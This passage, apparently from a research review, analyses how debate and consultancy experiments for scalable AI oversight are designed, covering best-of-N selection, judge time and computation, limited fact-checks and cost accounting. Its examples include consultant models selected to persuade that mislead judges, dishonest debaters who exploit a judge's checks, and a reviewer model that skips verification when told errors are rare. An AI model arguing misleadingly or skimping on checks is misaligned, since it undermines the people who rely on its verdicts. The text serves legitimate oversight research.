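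The main experiment used best-of-16 for both protocols, so debate's 22-point lead with model judges was measured at N = 16. Based on Khan and colleagues' evidence, a smaller N would have narrowed that lead by lowering judges' accuracy in debate and raising it in consultancy. Debate would probably still have led with human judges, because it was ahead in their first trial, which used single drafts. However, the experimenters had not yet equalised the transcripts, so debate's extra text may have contributed to its lead in that trial.

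The effect of going from one draft to several is also hard to interpret, because the experimenters changed the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, at the same time. They used 0.4 for single drafts and 0.8 for 2 to 16 drafts, since selection works better with a varied set. Comparisons between 4 and 16 drafts avoid this problem. For 32 drafts, they raised the debaters' temperature again, to 1.0, and suggest that this may be why GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16.

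With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge, increasing the number of drafts from 4 to 16 brought only a small gain. A debater that used the most persuasive of 16 drafts won 53% of verdicts against one that chose from 4, and just over 50% against one that chose from 8.

### Using the judge's own model as the scorer

The scoring model determines which kind of persuasiveness is selected for. Khan and colleagues normally used GPT-4-Turbo both to score drafts and to judge. When they used GPT-4-Base for scoring instead, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' strength. They did not re-rate the debaters after changing the scorer, which makes the relationship with strength uncertain but does not affect the finding that accuracy fell. GPT-4-Base also had a strong bias towards one answer position, which may have made it a poor scorer for any judge.

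Khan and colleagues then matched the scorer to the judge to maximise debate accuracy. This is a reasonable way to tune debate, but it is not neutral when comparing debate with consultancy. Consultancy used the same scorer, and a scorer that predicts the judge well should also be good at finding speeches that mislead the judge. Matching may therefore have raised debate's score while lowering consultancy's. The experiment with GPT-4-Base covered only debates, so it did not test the effect on consultancy.

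The benefit to debate extended to judges other than the model that had scored the drafts. Accuracy rose with debater strength when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates whose drafts GPT-4-Turbo had scored. When people judged, the scorer was necessarily different from the judge.

### Drafts or critiques for the same number of calls

Speakers can also use extra calls to revise a speech. In critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several critiques of a draft. A scoring model chooses the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the speech in response.

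Khan and colleagues compared this combined method with plain selection at sixteen calls per speech and concluded that plain selection was more persuasive. Plain selection used best-of-16, while the combined method used four calls for the first drafts, eight for the critiques and four for the rewritten drafts.

The two versions never played each other in the tournament, so the conclusion is based on their ratings. GPT-4-Turbo with the combined method did play GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8, which uses half as many calls. Best-of-8 won 57% of verdicts from the GPT-4-Turbo judge, 54% from Claude 2.1 and 50% from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

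The final rankings of the twenty debaters show that the result depends on who judges:

| Debater, with 16 calls per speech | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 with 8 critiques | 8th | 5th | 4th |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 4th | 7th | 8th |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 with 8 critiques | 7th | 6th | 5th |

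For GPT-4-Turbo debaters, plain selection ranked higher than the version with critiques under every judge. For Claude 2.1 debaters, it ranked higher only when the judge was the model that had scored the drafts, and lower under the other two judges. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between scorer and judge. Best-of-16 relies more on the scorer because it chooses one speech from sixteen, while the combined method chooses one from four twice. Best-of-16 should therefore gain more when the scorer's preferences match the judge's.

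Two methods that both use sixteen calls may also involve different amounts of work. The program generated three candidates for each speech to enforce the word limits, so best-of-16 started from 48 candidates. The critiques had no enforced range of lengths, so the program may not have generated extras. If it did not, the combined method started from 24 candidate speeches and eight critiques.

In one of the smaller trials with human judges, consultants used best-of-16, while debaters used best-of-4 with six critiques, or fourteen calls by the same count. Any difference in results could come from the protocol or from the way the speakers refined their speeches.

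### Best-of-4 in debates only

Kenton and colleagues appear to have applied selection only to debate. They say that debaters in their main comparison used best-of-4, but they mention no selection for consultants. They also adapted the scoring prompt from the prompt for debate judges. The natural reading is that consultants wrote single drafts, though they never say so outright. If so, a three-round debate started from 24 drafts and a three-round consultancy from three.

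Using selection only for debaters probably did not produce debate's lead over consultancy. When Kenton and colleagues had debaters generate one draft instead of four, judge accuracy did not fall substantially. If selection harms consultancy, as it did in Khan and colleagues' study, leaving it out may even have helped consultancy. In a separate experiment with one-round debates, choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy.

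Kenton and colleagues also selected drafts differently, because they had no access to the debater model's probabilities and could not score drafts as Khan and colleagues did. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro all four drafts together and asked it to pick the most persuasive, which they considered more principled than pitting each draft against a dummy. They used the debater model to choose, even when a weaker model would be judging, because they expected the debater model to be the best judge of arguments.

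Selection could have had so little effect for several reasons. Choosing among four drafts allows much less drift than choosing among sixteen, and in most conditions the scorer was a different model from the judge. Many of the tasks also let the judge see everything, so the verdict depended less on the speeches. Kenton and colleagues conclude that their version of best-of-N did not help. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since they too use selection as a substitute for training.

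### Measuring how selection changes debate's lead

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested directly whether selection helps one protocol more than the other. They held each speaker's answer fixed and compared single speeches with the best of four, in both debate and consultancy. The quantity of interest is a difference in differences:

(*debate*₄ − *debate*₁) − (*consultancy*₄ − *consultancy*₁),

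where each term is the judge's accuracy with the given number of drafts. A positive value means that selection improved debate more than it improved consultancy.

The largest effect was on the ARC-AGI puzzles with GPT-5-mini arguing, GPT-5-nano judging, and one proposer:

| | One draft | Best of four | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% | +7.5 |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% | −3.0 |
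| Debate's lead, points | −5.4 | +5.1 | +10.5 |

Here the winning protocol depends on N, even when N is the same for both protocols. An experimenter who used single drafts would recommend consultancy, while one who chose from four drafts would recommend debate.

With the Qwen models, the corresponding change on the puzzles was +8.8 points. On the programming tasks, selection favoured consultancy slightly, by 1.9 points with the GPT-5 models (p = 0.009) and 2.3 with Qwen (p < 0.001). The other four comparisons, all with two proposers, showed no significant effect. Running eight tests makes a false positive more likely, and the 1.9-point result would not remain significant after a strict correction for that. The two results on the puzzles are much larger and have p-values below 0.001.

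Selection helped debate mainly by making the judge reject more wrong answers. In the GPT-5 puzzle condition, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 14.7 percentage points in debate but stayed about the same in consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that selection helps debate more because debate speeches vary more in quality. They also note that GPT-5-mini solved most of the programming tasks, so neither protocol had much room to improve there.

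These consultants argued for their own answers, so the result does not depend on making half of them defend a wrong one. The result supports Khan and colleagues' finding that selection can help debate and hurt consultancy, but the programming results show that the effect depends on the task.

### Four ways to control for selection

An experimenter can equalise N, the total number of drafts or the persuasiveness of the speakers, or vary N in both protocols. Each design answers a different question:

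| Control | Example with three rounds | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same N | Best-of-16 in both | Which protocol does better when speakers put the same effort into each speech? |
| Same total number of drafts | Debate with best-of-8, consultancy with best-of-16 | Which does better with the same number of attempts at persuasion? |
| Same measured persuasiveness | A different N for each, chosen by a test | Which copes better with equally persuasive speakers? |
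| A range of N | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in both | How does each protocol respond as selection increases? |

Using the same N makes sense if the aim is to imitate training. A developer who rewarded consultants for convincing the judge would also get more persuasive consultants, so the harm they do to accuracy is a real weakness of consultancy. But selection may exaggerate this weakness, since training had no clear effect on consultancy's accuracy in Arnesen and colleagues' study.

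The same design can be unfair to consultancy when the goal is to get the best verdicts from an existing model. If selecting the most persuasive consultant speech lowers accuracy, a user can simply generate one draft. The fair comparison may then be between best-of-16 debate and best-of-1 consultancy, with the saved computation available for something more useful.

Equalising the total number of drafts can widen or shrink debate's lead over consultancy, depending on which protocol is adjusted. A three-round debate with best-of-16 uses 96 drafts, and a consultancy uses 48. An experimenter could equalise the totals by raising consultancy to best-of-32, but if more selection makes consultants more misleading, this lowers consultancy's score and widens the lead. Cutting debate to best-of-8 instead would tend to shrink the lead. Equal totals also don't guarantee equal drift. With debate at best-of-8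 and consultancy at best-of-16, each uses 48 drafts, but the maximum drift is 7.2 nats over the debate and 5.5 over the consultancy.

Matching persuasiveness is the control most relevant to future models, which may be highly persuasive whether or not anyone selects their speeches. It is also the hardest control to carry out. Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness by its wins against a reference opponent and a consultant's by how often the judge believed it, so a 60% win rate means something different for each. Rating scales also differ between studies. A 100-point lead implies a 64% win rate on Khan and colleagues' Elo scale and 61% on Kenton and colleagues'.

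The experimenter also has to measure persuasiveness with the judge who will give the verdicts, because speakers whom a model finds equally persuasive may not be equally persuasive to people. In a study by Khan and colleagues, human accuracy was very similar for debates by Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79 by model judges) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60), despite the 139-point gap. Accuracy was clearly higher for debates by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated 141), which was only 62 points above Claude 2.1.

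One workable test is to show the judge single speeches, each paired with the same dummy reply, and record how often the judge believes them. This would put debaters and consultants on the same scale, at least for their openings. The experimenter should measure right and wrong speakers separately, because a consultant that persuades the judge 90% of the time when right and 50% when wrong has the same average as one that persuades the judge 70% of the time in both cases. The judge would be 70% accurate with the first consultant but no better than chance with the second.

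Running both protocols over a range of N requires fewer assumptions. It shows how far one protocol leads at each N and whether the ranking changes, as it did on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It also lets a reader compare the protocols at their best values of N, provided the experimenter picks those values on one set of questions and tests them on another. Temperature, length limits and the scoring model should stay the same, or their effects will be mixed with the effect of selection.

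For one-round protocols, most of this range requires no extra drafts. An experimenter can write and score sixteen drafts once, then pick the highest-scoring draft from random subsets of one, two, four or eight and ask the judge for a verdict on each pick. Later rounds need new drafts, because changing an opening changes what the speakers have to answer.

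## The judge's time and computation

Two judges can put very different amounts of work into the same 900-word transcript. One may skim it, while the other rereads the quotations, asks questions between rounds and thinks for ten minutes. Model judges vary too, because they can reason at length before a verdict or give several verdicts on one transcript. The protocol itself can also change how much work a judge does, for example by making the judge feel that someone else has already done the checking.

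### Time limits for human judges

Early experiments with human judges put them at a disadvantage by limiting their time. A QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a judge who can open it for only a minute or two needs help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with the story and another 30 to choose an answer. In one condition, workers had only the story. In another, they also had short quotations chosen to support each answer, and in a third they had the quotations and a written argument for each side. The quotations raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further.

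Every condition had the same time limit, but workers who were shown arguments had more to read. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus an average of 2.4 quotations of up to 250 characters each. At those limits, reading both sides at 240 words a minute would take about a minute and a half, leaving no time to search the story. The median worker took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them, so many probably skimmed. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them later.

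A longer time limit might not have changed the result. In pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy barely changed for workers who had the arguments. Workers who spent longer on average were also no more accurate, but this is weaker evidence, since slow readers may need the extra time to reach the same accuracy.

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the team added counter-arguments and used a pilot to set the time limit. The 16 best pilot judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first arguments, 56 on the counter-arguments and 117 on the story. The team then allowed five minutes per judgement, enough for a fairly slow judge to read the first arguments and consult the story. Under the original bonus scheme, judges chose the right answer 72% of the time after reading both rounds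 of argument and 75% with quotations alone, but the difference was not significant. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to explain this result.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) also set a five-minute limit, but let people question a model that had the story. Nobody told the model which answer to defend, so the procedure resembles open consultancy. Accuracy was 49% for people alone and 77% for people with the model.

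The same team set no time limit for a second task, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Conversations on this task averaged 10.9 turns, compared with 6.3 for the stories. People also found it useful to restart the conversation and ask about each possible answer separately, which they rarely did with the stories. Bowman and colleagues suspect that the time limit partly caused both differences. If so, a tight limit will most harm protocols in which the judge has to ask questions.

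A time limit handicaps some judges more than others. One participant answered 89% of the story questions correctly without the model, while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues thought this person was probably an unusually fast reader and excluded their results, because the experiment needed judges who knew less than the model. Hiding the story from judges altogether avoids this problem.

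### Measuring the minutes

A time limit shows only the most time a judge could have spent. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, either alone or with an AI assistant. The study's website stopped each review after ten minutes and also logged the time spent on each requirement. Court staff usually take about four minutes per case, but the participants had less experience.

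When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Under such a rule, a reviewer who runs out of time is recorded as approving. In a comparison of debate with consultancy, the slower protocol would get extra acceptances unrelated to the arguments. Experimenters should count timeouts separately.

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of more than nine minutes per judgement. Reading a 900-word transcript once takes just under four minutes at 240 words a minute. The judges probably spent much of the remaining time rereading, questioning the speakers and explaining their verdicts. The nine-minute average combines all the protocols, so it does not show whether debates took longer than consultancies.

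### Reading a transcript or taking part

Khan and colleagues ran each protocol in two forms to control for how much the human judge took part. In the static form, the judge read a finished transcript and gave one verdict. In the interactive form, the judge could also comment or ask questions after the first and second rounds. Consultancy needs someone to ask questions, so GPT-4-Turbo asked them in the static form.

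Human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, so interaction took more of their time without improving their verdicts. Interaction made model judges less accurate in debates. The evidence that human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy was stronger in the static form (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048).

Static sessions give the human judge the same role in debate and consultancy, but they stop the consultancy judge from choosing the questions, which are the main defence against a dishonest consultant. Interactive sessions allow those questions, but the judge's effort can vary. Debate's lead is more convincing because it appeared in both kinds of session.

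In the survey of 16 human judges partway through the trials, 75% said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and 19% saw no difference. Khan and colleagues had not yet matched transcript lengths, so the judges may have found debates easier despite having more to read. If debates take less effort, a tight time limit would favour them. But "easier" could also mean that judges felt surer of their answers, and only recorded times could show whether they worked faster.

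An experimenter can also save human time by asking for a second opinion only when the first judge is unsure. In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the less confident verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, so a second judge would have far more errors to correct among them than among the confident ones.

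### Repeated verdicts

A model judge can judge the same transcript more than once, which is the closest it comes to getting a second opinion. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times, with step-by-step reasoning and some randomness, and took the majority verdict. Three votes cut the number of errors by 19%, or four percentage points, and further votes did not help. These figures imply that the error rate fell from about 21% to 17%. If the errors had been independent, three votes would have cut it to about 11%, so the judge often repeated its mistakes.

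Voting lowered accuracy in consultancy by up to half a percentage point. A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has, including a tendency to believe the consultant. Suppose a judge believes 90% of consultants who are right and 80% of those who are wrong, which gives an accuracy of 55%. With three independent votes, the judge believes 97% of those who are right and 90% of those who are wrong, and accuracy drops to about 54%.

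A second verdict is more useful in consultancy if the judge hears a consultant for the other answer, as in Arnesen and colleagues' ensembled consultancy. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 79.2% on easy questions and from 56.7% to 59.3% on hard ones, but the method requires a second consultant.

Pooling verdicts from different people worked better. Each question in Khan and colleagues' main experiment had four to eight human verdicts per protocol. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It also raised accuracy in consultancy, which pooling a model judge's verdicts had not done. This may be because different people make more varied mistakes than one model judging repeatedly.

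Khan and colleagues could not tell whether pooling verdicts mainly corrected judges' mistakes or evened out differences in how well the debaters had argued. In interactive sessions, each judge's questions led to a different transcript, so six verdicts required six debates. To measure the value of extra judges alone, an experimenter should give them all the same transcript.

### Swapping the order of the answers

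Model judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Khan and colleagues swapped the answers and averaged accuracy over both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores 50%.

This use of a second verdict makes the measurement fairer but does not improve any individual verdict. The extra time and computation count as part of running the experiment, not as part of using the protocol, unless a user combines the two verdicts, for instance by sending every case where they disagree to a person.

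Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between using both orders and using one random order, and concluded that randomising was enough. Using both orders also doubled the debaters' work in their study, because they generated a new debate for the reversed order, whereas Khan and colleagues reused the same speeches. Kenton and colleagues' judges often showed more position bias in debate than in the other protocols, so an experimenter who neither swaps nor randomises the order could distort debate's score more than consultancy's.

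### More reasoning and larger judges

More reasoning does not always make a judge more accurate. When Kenton and colleagues told their judges to reason step by step before answering, accuracy either fell or did not change significantly. They suspect weaker judges followed their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning in the speeches. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo became a better judge when they trained it to give only the letter of the correct answer, but a worse one when they trained it to imitate people's written reasoning.

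Showing the judge worked examples also adds computation, because the judge has to process more text. Up to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points in Khan and colleagues' tests, but six examples made no significant difference for Kenton and colleagues' judges.

Those experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In the 2026 study of code and logic by Elasky and colleagues, judges often did their own check before ruling. For the three pairs where debate helped, they did so in 78–100% of the correct verdicts reviewed. The judge in the smaller Qwen pair did so in 61–67% without a critic and 25–53% with one, a smaller drop than gpt-oss's. Giving a judge the same reasoning allowance in both protocols does not ensure that it does the same amount of checking in each.

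*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests how trust affects a model's effort when it reviews drafts for errors. Errors occurred in 30% of the drafts. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. Across the whole experiment, the model corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it.

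The experiment used one reviewer model, and its instructions stated the penalties for checking and for mistakes, so the effect may differ in size in debate. A critic could still have a similar influence if the judge assumes the critic has already caught any errors.

An experimenter can also spend more on judging by using a larger model. Elasky and colleagues kept the code transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written the speeches. They tried both judges with the original instructions, which demanded an independent check, and with the simpler ones. The scores are macro-F1:

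| Judge and instructions | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The larger judge helped consultancy a great deal but barely affected debate. It could find many of the errors in the proposer's answer by itself, so it needed a critic less. However, the larger judge is as capable as the speakers, so the experiment no longer tests whether a weak judge can oversee stronger models. Giving a human judge enough time to read the whole story causes the same problem.

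The 122B model can also assess the answer as a critic instead of as the judge. With the original instructions, the 35B judge scored 0.846 when given the critic's opening, while the 122B judge scored 0.801 when given only the answer. Both arrangements use the 122B model once to write the answer and once to assess it, but the critic arrangement also needs a verdict from the 35B model. The 122B model may have assessed answers better as a critic than as a judge because of the critic's instructions or the amount of reasoning it did in that role.

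### A limited number of fact-checks

Some judges can check claims against a source, but only a few times. One experimenter tested this situation using debates about three invented worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had a page-long description of the world, argued for opposite answers to 106 questions. The judge didn't have the description but could ask another copy of the 70B model whether it supported a particular statement, and that copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

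The experimenter used two judges, the 70B model and a much smaller 8B model, and varied the number of checks. The table gives the share of debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer:

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

A few checks made both judges worse. The 70B judge made no errors with 20 checks, but that condition had only 39 debates, compared with 318 in the others. A judge with an error rate of 1.9% would make no errors in 39 debates nearly half the time, so the result does not show that 20 checks are better than none.

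The experimenter examined cases that the judges got right without checks but wrong with them. For the 70B judge, the checker had rejected a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater in about 60% of these cases. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

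The 8B judge more often chose the wrong thing to check. In about 80% of its cases, it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's argument. A better checker would mainly help with the first problem. To avoid the second, the judge needs to choose its questions well.

The test included only debates, so it does not show how limited checking affects consultancy. Giving each protocol five checks would not necessarily cover both equally well, because a debate of the same length may contain claims for both answers that need checking, whereas a consultancy presents only one side. But in a debate, an opponent can point the judge to the claim most worth checking.

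### What to fix and what to record

Experimenters should keep the same conditions across protocols wherever they can do so without changing how a protocol works. These conditions include the judge model, its access to the source, the rule for ordering answers, the number of verdicts and the maximum number of fact-checks. Instructions should differ only where the protocol requires it. Limits on time and reasoning tokens should be the same and high enough that judges rarely reach them, unless the experiment is about judging under pressure.

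Within those limits, recording effort is better than forcing it to be equal. Useful measures for people are minutes per verdict, the number of questions and the number of timeouts. For models, they are reasoning tokens, verdicts and lookups. If debate lets people reach the same accuracy in less time, making them stay for the full ten minutes hides that benefit. If a critic makes a judge stop checking, the drop in effort is also an effect of debate, and the experimenter needs to see it. The per-round penalty used by Michael and colleagues discourages long sessions, but it does not measure effort, because a judge can spend one minute or ten on a round.

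Giving the judge equal computation under both protocols can still favour one of them, because they benefit from different kinds of extra work. Going from one vote to three widened debate's lead by about four points with the GPT-4-Turbo judge. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model reduced debate's lead by almost eleven points under the original instructions. The sizes of these changes are not directly comparable because the experiments used different tasks and measures. Experimenters should therefore test both protocols with several amounts of judge computation and report whether the extra computation went into more votes, longer reasoning or a larger model.

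## Adding up costs and comparing protocols at equal cost

Drafts, speeches, verdicts and a judge's minutes all cost money. An experimenter can add up what each protocol costs and compare protocols at the same total, without equalising every resource separately. The cost of one verdict is

*cost* = Σ (*a*ₖ*x*ₖ + *b*ₖ*y*ₖ) + *wh*.

The sum covers every model call *k*, in which a model reads *x*ₖ tokens at a price of *a*ₖ each and writes *y*ₖ tokens at a price of *b*ₖ each. Written tokens include private reasoning and drafts that the program throws away. In the last term, *h* is the number of hours a human judge works and *w* is the hourly wage. If the judge is a model, its questions and verdicts go into the sum as calls instead.

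The total also depends on which costs the experimenter includes. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) calls this choice the accounting boundary and finds that studies of AI systems often omit some costs, such as those of the model that judges the answers or the search for good settings. The costs Elasky and colleagues published for their code and logic experiments cover only the calls that a protocol adds to an existing answer. They exclude the cost of writing that answer and of failed and exploratory runs. For the larger Qwen pair, a verdict on the answer alone cost 1.6 cents, and adding the critic's opening raised that to 2.1 cents, a 31% increase. If writing the answer cost another 2 cents (an illustrative figure), the increase would be 14%.

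### Calls, tokens, operations, money and time

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares a three-round debate among three small models with a majority vote over nine independent answers, without a separate judge in either case. The debate was no more accurate than the vote. The two methods generated numbers of tokens within 6% of each other, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models reread one another's answers every round. The debate also took 1.6 times as long, because its rounds had to run in sequence, while the nine independent answers could be generated in parallel.

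A budget that counts only generated tokens leaves out the tokens models read each time they reread a growing transcript. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* uses such a budget for its seven-call debates, which used about 85% of their allowance for rebuttals but only about 15% for closing speeches and the final verdict. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) instead counts the text each model reads from the others against that model's budget, which leaves it fewer tokens for its own reasoning.

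Counting arithmetic operations captures the extra computation that a large model usually needs per token compared with a small one. However, outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model to calculate the number of operations. Prices are easier to find, but they also reflect the seller's profit margin and can change suddenly. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, judge models ranged in price from nothing to $30 per million tokens read.

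Elasky and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of measure can matter. The table gives the cost of a debate divided by the cost of a consultancy:

| Debater and judge | Tokens | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.4 |

With the Gemini models, a debate cost more than twice as much as a consultancy but apparently finished sooner. The times are rough, since they come from reruns of five tasks, and one of the Gemini consultancies hit a 20-minute limit. With the Claude models, the two protocols cost almost the same, but a debate took about seven minutes longer. Someone labelling training data overnight would care mostly about the money, but someone checking an answer before a user sees it might care more about the wait.

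### Pricing one debate and one consultancy

In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues used three rounds, sixteen drafts per speech and three candidates per draft. A debate has six speeches, so it requires

6 × 16 × 3 = 288 candidates,

while a consultancy has three speeches and requires 144. The target was 100 words for a debater and 200 for a consultant. Both protocols therefore generate about 28,800 words of argument, or roughly 38,400 tokens at four tokens for every three words. Debate needs twice as many candidates to produce the same amount of text.

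The largest difference in compute comes from reading the story. The median story is about 7,000 tokens, more than fifty times the length of a debater's speech. If every candidate requires a fresh reading, the debaters read about 2 million tokens of story and the consultant about 1 million. Providers can avoid much of this work through prompt caching, which stores the model's processing of a text for reuse. They can also return several candidates from a single reading.

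The next table shows what the story and the arguments cost under three ways of charging, at illustrative prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written.

| Charge for reading the story | Debate | Consultancy | Debate relative to consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price for every candidate | $4.42 | $2.40 | 1.84 |
| Full price once, then a tenth of the price | $0.80 | $0.60 | 1.34 |
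| Full price once per speech | $0.47 | $0.43 | 1.10 |

Debate costs 84% more than consultancy in the first row and only 10% more in the last, although the speakers write the same words. Khan and colleagues' program requested all the candidates for a speech with one prompt, so the last row is the closest match if the provider charged for each prompt only once.

These totals omit the cost of the instructions, the earlier speeches that each speaker rereads, and the judge's questions. They also omit the cost of scoring the drafts, which takes 96 calls for a debate and 48 for a consultancy. The scorer doesn't read the story, so at the same prices these calls add only about 8 cents to the debate and 5 cents to the consultancy.

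Private reasoning could be much more expensive. If every candidate contains *r* words of it, the ratio of words written in debate to words written in consultancy is

288(100 + *r*) / 144(200 + *r*) = 2(100 + *r*) / (200 + *r*).

Without private reasoning, the ratio is 1. It rises to 1.33 with 100 words of private reasoning per candidate and to 1.83 with 1,000. When models think at length before every speech, debate requires them to write nearly twice as many words as consultancy, even if the visible arguments have the same total length. This assumes that a consultant thinks no longer than a debater, although its speech is twice as long.

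A human judge can cost more than all the models combined. Judges in Khan and colleagues' study spent just over nine minutes per verdict on average, which comes to about $3 at an illustrative wage of $20 an hour. In the middle row of the table, a debate costs 20 cents more than a consultancy, so at that wage debate would be cheaper overall if it saved the judge more than 36 seconds.

### The cost of the experiment and the cost of use

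Khan and colleagues needed two runs per question to measure assigned consultancy with model judges. Together, the runs require 288 candidates, as many as one debate, but produce twice as many words of argument. At the prices in the middle row, the experimenter spends about $1.20 per question on consultancy and $0.80 on debate. Someone using consultancy rather than measuring it needs only one run and pays $0.60.

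Reporting total spending would therefore make consultancy look 50% more expensive than debate, when it is 25% cheaper to use. The cost of the experiment still matters to anyone planning to repeat it.

### Whether running costs matter if the aim is training

Kenton and colleagues did not discuss compute costs in their 2024 paper. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this odd, since spending compute seemed to him to be the main thing the protocols did. He asked Claude for rough estimates, and it put consultancy at 6–8 times the cost of asking the judge model directly and debate at 8–10 times. He added that best-of-N would multiply these figures by N, and that the speakers' higher prices would raise them further.

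A simple count of calls gives similar numbers for consultancy and debate. A three-round consultancy in which the judge asks two questions takes six calls: three speeches, two questions and a verdict. A three-round debate with a silent judge takes seven, for six speeches and a verdict. But if Kenton and colleagues used best-of-4 for debaters only, as seems likely, a debate would have taken 24 drafts, six calls to choose among them and a verdict. That makes 31 calls, about five times as many as the consultancy and a much larger gap than the headline multiples.

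Such multiples do not carry over well from one study to another. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a debate cost about 3 to 8 times as much as a verdict on the answer alone, depending on the models. Their baseline also differs from Mowshowitz's, because their judge assesses an existing answer instead of answering the question.

Zachary Kenton replied that the estimates were for the wrong cost. His team had tested the protocols without training as a cheap way to prepare for training experiments. In the intended use, the judge's verdicts would train a model, and the developer would spread the cost of that training over all the model's later uses. A user would typically sample one answer from the trained model. Developers could also run whole debates after training, for instance to monitor the model, but Kenton saw little advantage in this.

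Emadi's formula for lifetime cost makes it possible to check both positions. If updates are free and every use costs the same,

*lifetime cost* = *D* + *Nr*,

where *D* is the cost of development, *N* is the number of uses and *r* is the cost of each use. In an invented example, one system costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 per query, and another costs 1,600 and 0.09. The second is cheaper up to 68,000 queries, and the first is cheaper beyond that.

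Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a developer trains a model on 200,000 verdicts from a model judge, at 80 cents for each debate or 60 cents for each consultancy. Training with debate then costs $40,000 more than training with consultancy. Spread over 10 million later answers, the difference is 0.4 cents per answer, which supports Kenton's point. Over 100,000 answers, it is 40 cents each. If people gave the verdicts instead, at nine minutes each, they would need 30,000 hours, which would cost $600,000 at $20 an hour and make the price of the debaters' calls a minor consideration.

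The cost still matters when it is spread, though. A developer with $120,000 to spend can buy 200,000 consultancies or 150,000 debates. Debate yields a quarter fewer verdicts, so each verdict would have to provide better training data to compensate. Testing whether it does requires training one model with each protocol on the same budget and comparing the models.

Mowshowitz's objection is strongest when people run the protocol every time they need an answer checked. Kenton and colleagues' accuracy figures describe that use, because their study involved no training. Kenton's reply is a good reason to measure training costs in later work, but readers who want to use debate to check answers still need to know the running costs.

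### What debate theory counts as a cost

Theoretical work on debate also measures the resources a protocol uses, but mostly in human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate describes a protocol by the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number of times the judge asks for a human judgement.

One of their theorems concerns a problem that a computer can solve in *T* steps with *S* units of memory while consulting human judgement. Ignoring constant factors, the honest debater needs *T* log *T* steps and the judge needs *S* log *T*. The judge requests a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. Their example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. Reading the whole contract for a single training label would be far too expensive, so the aim is to show a human rater a fixed number of sentences,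 however long the contract is.

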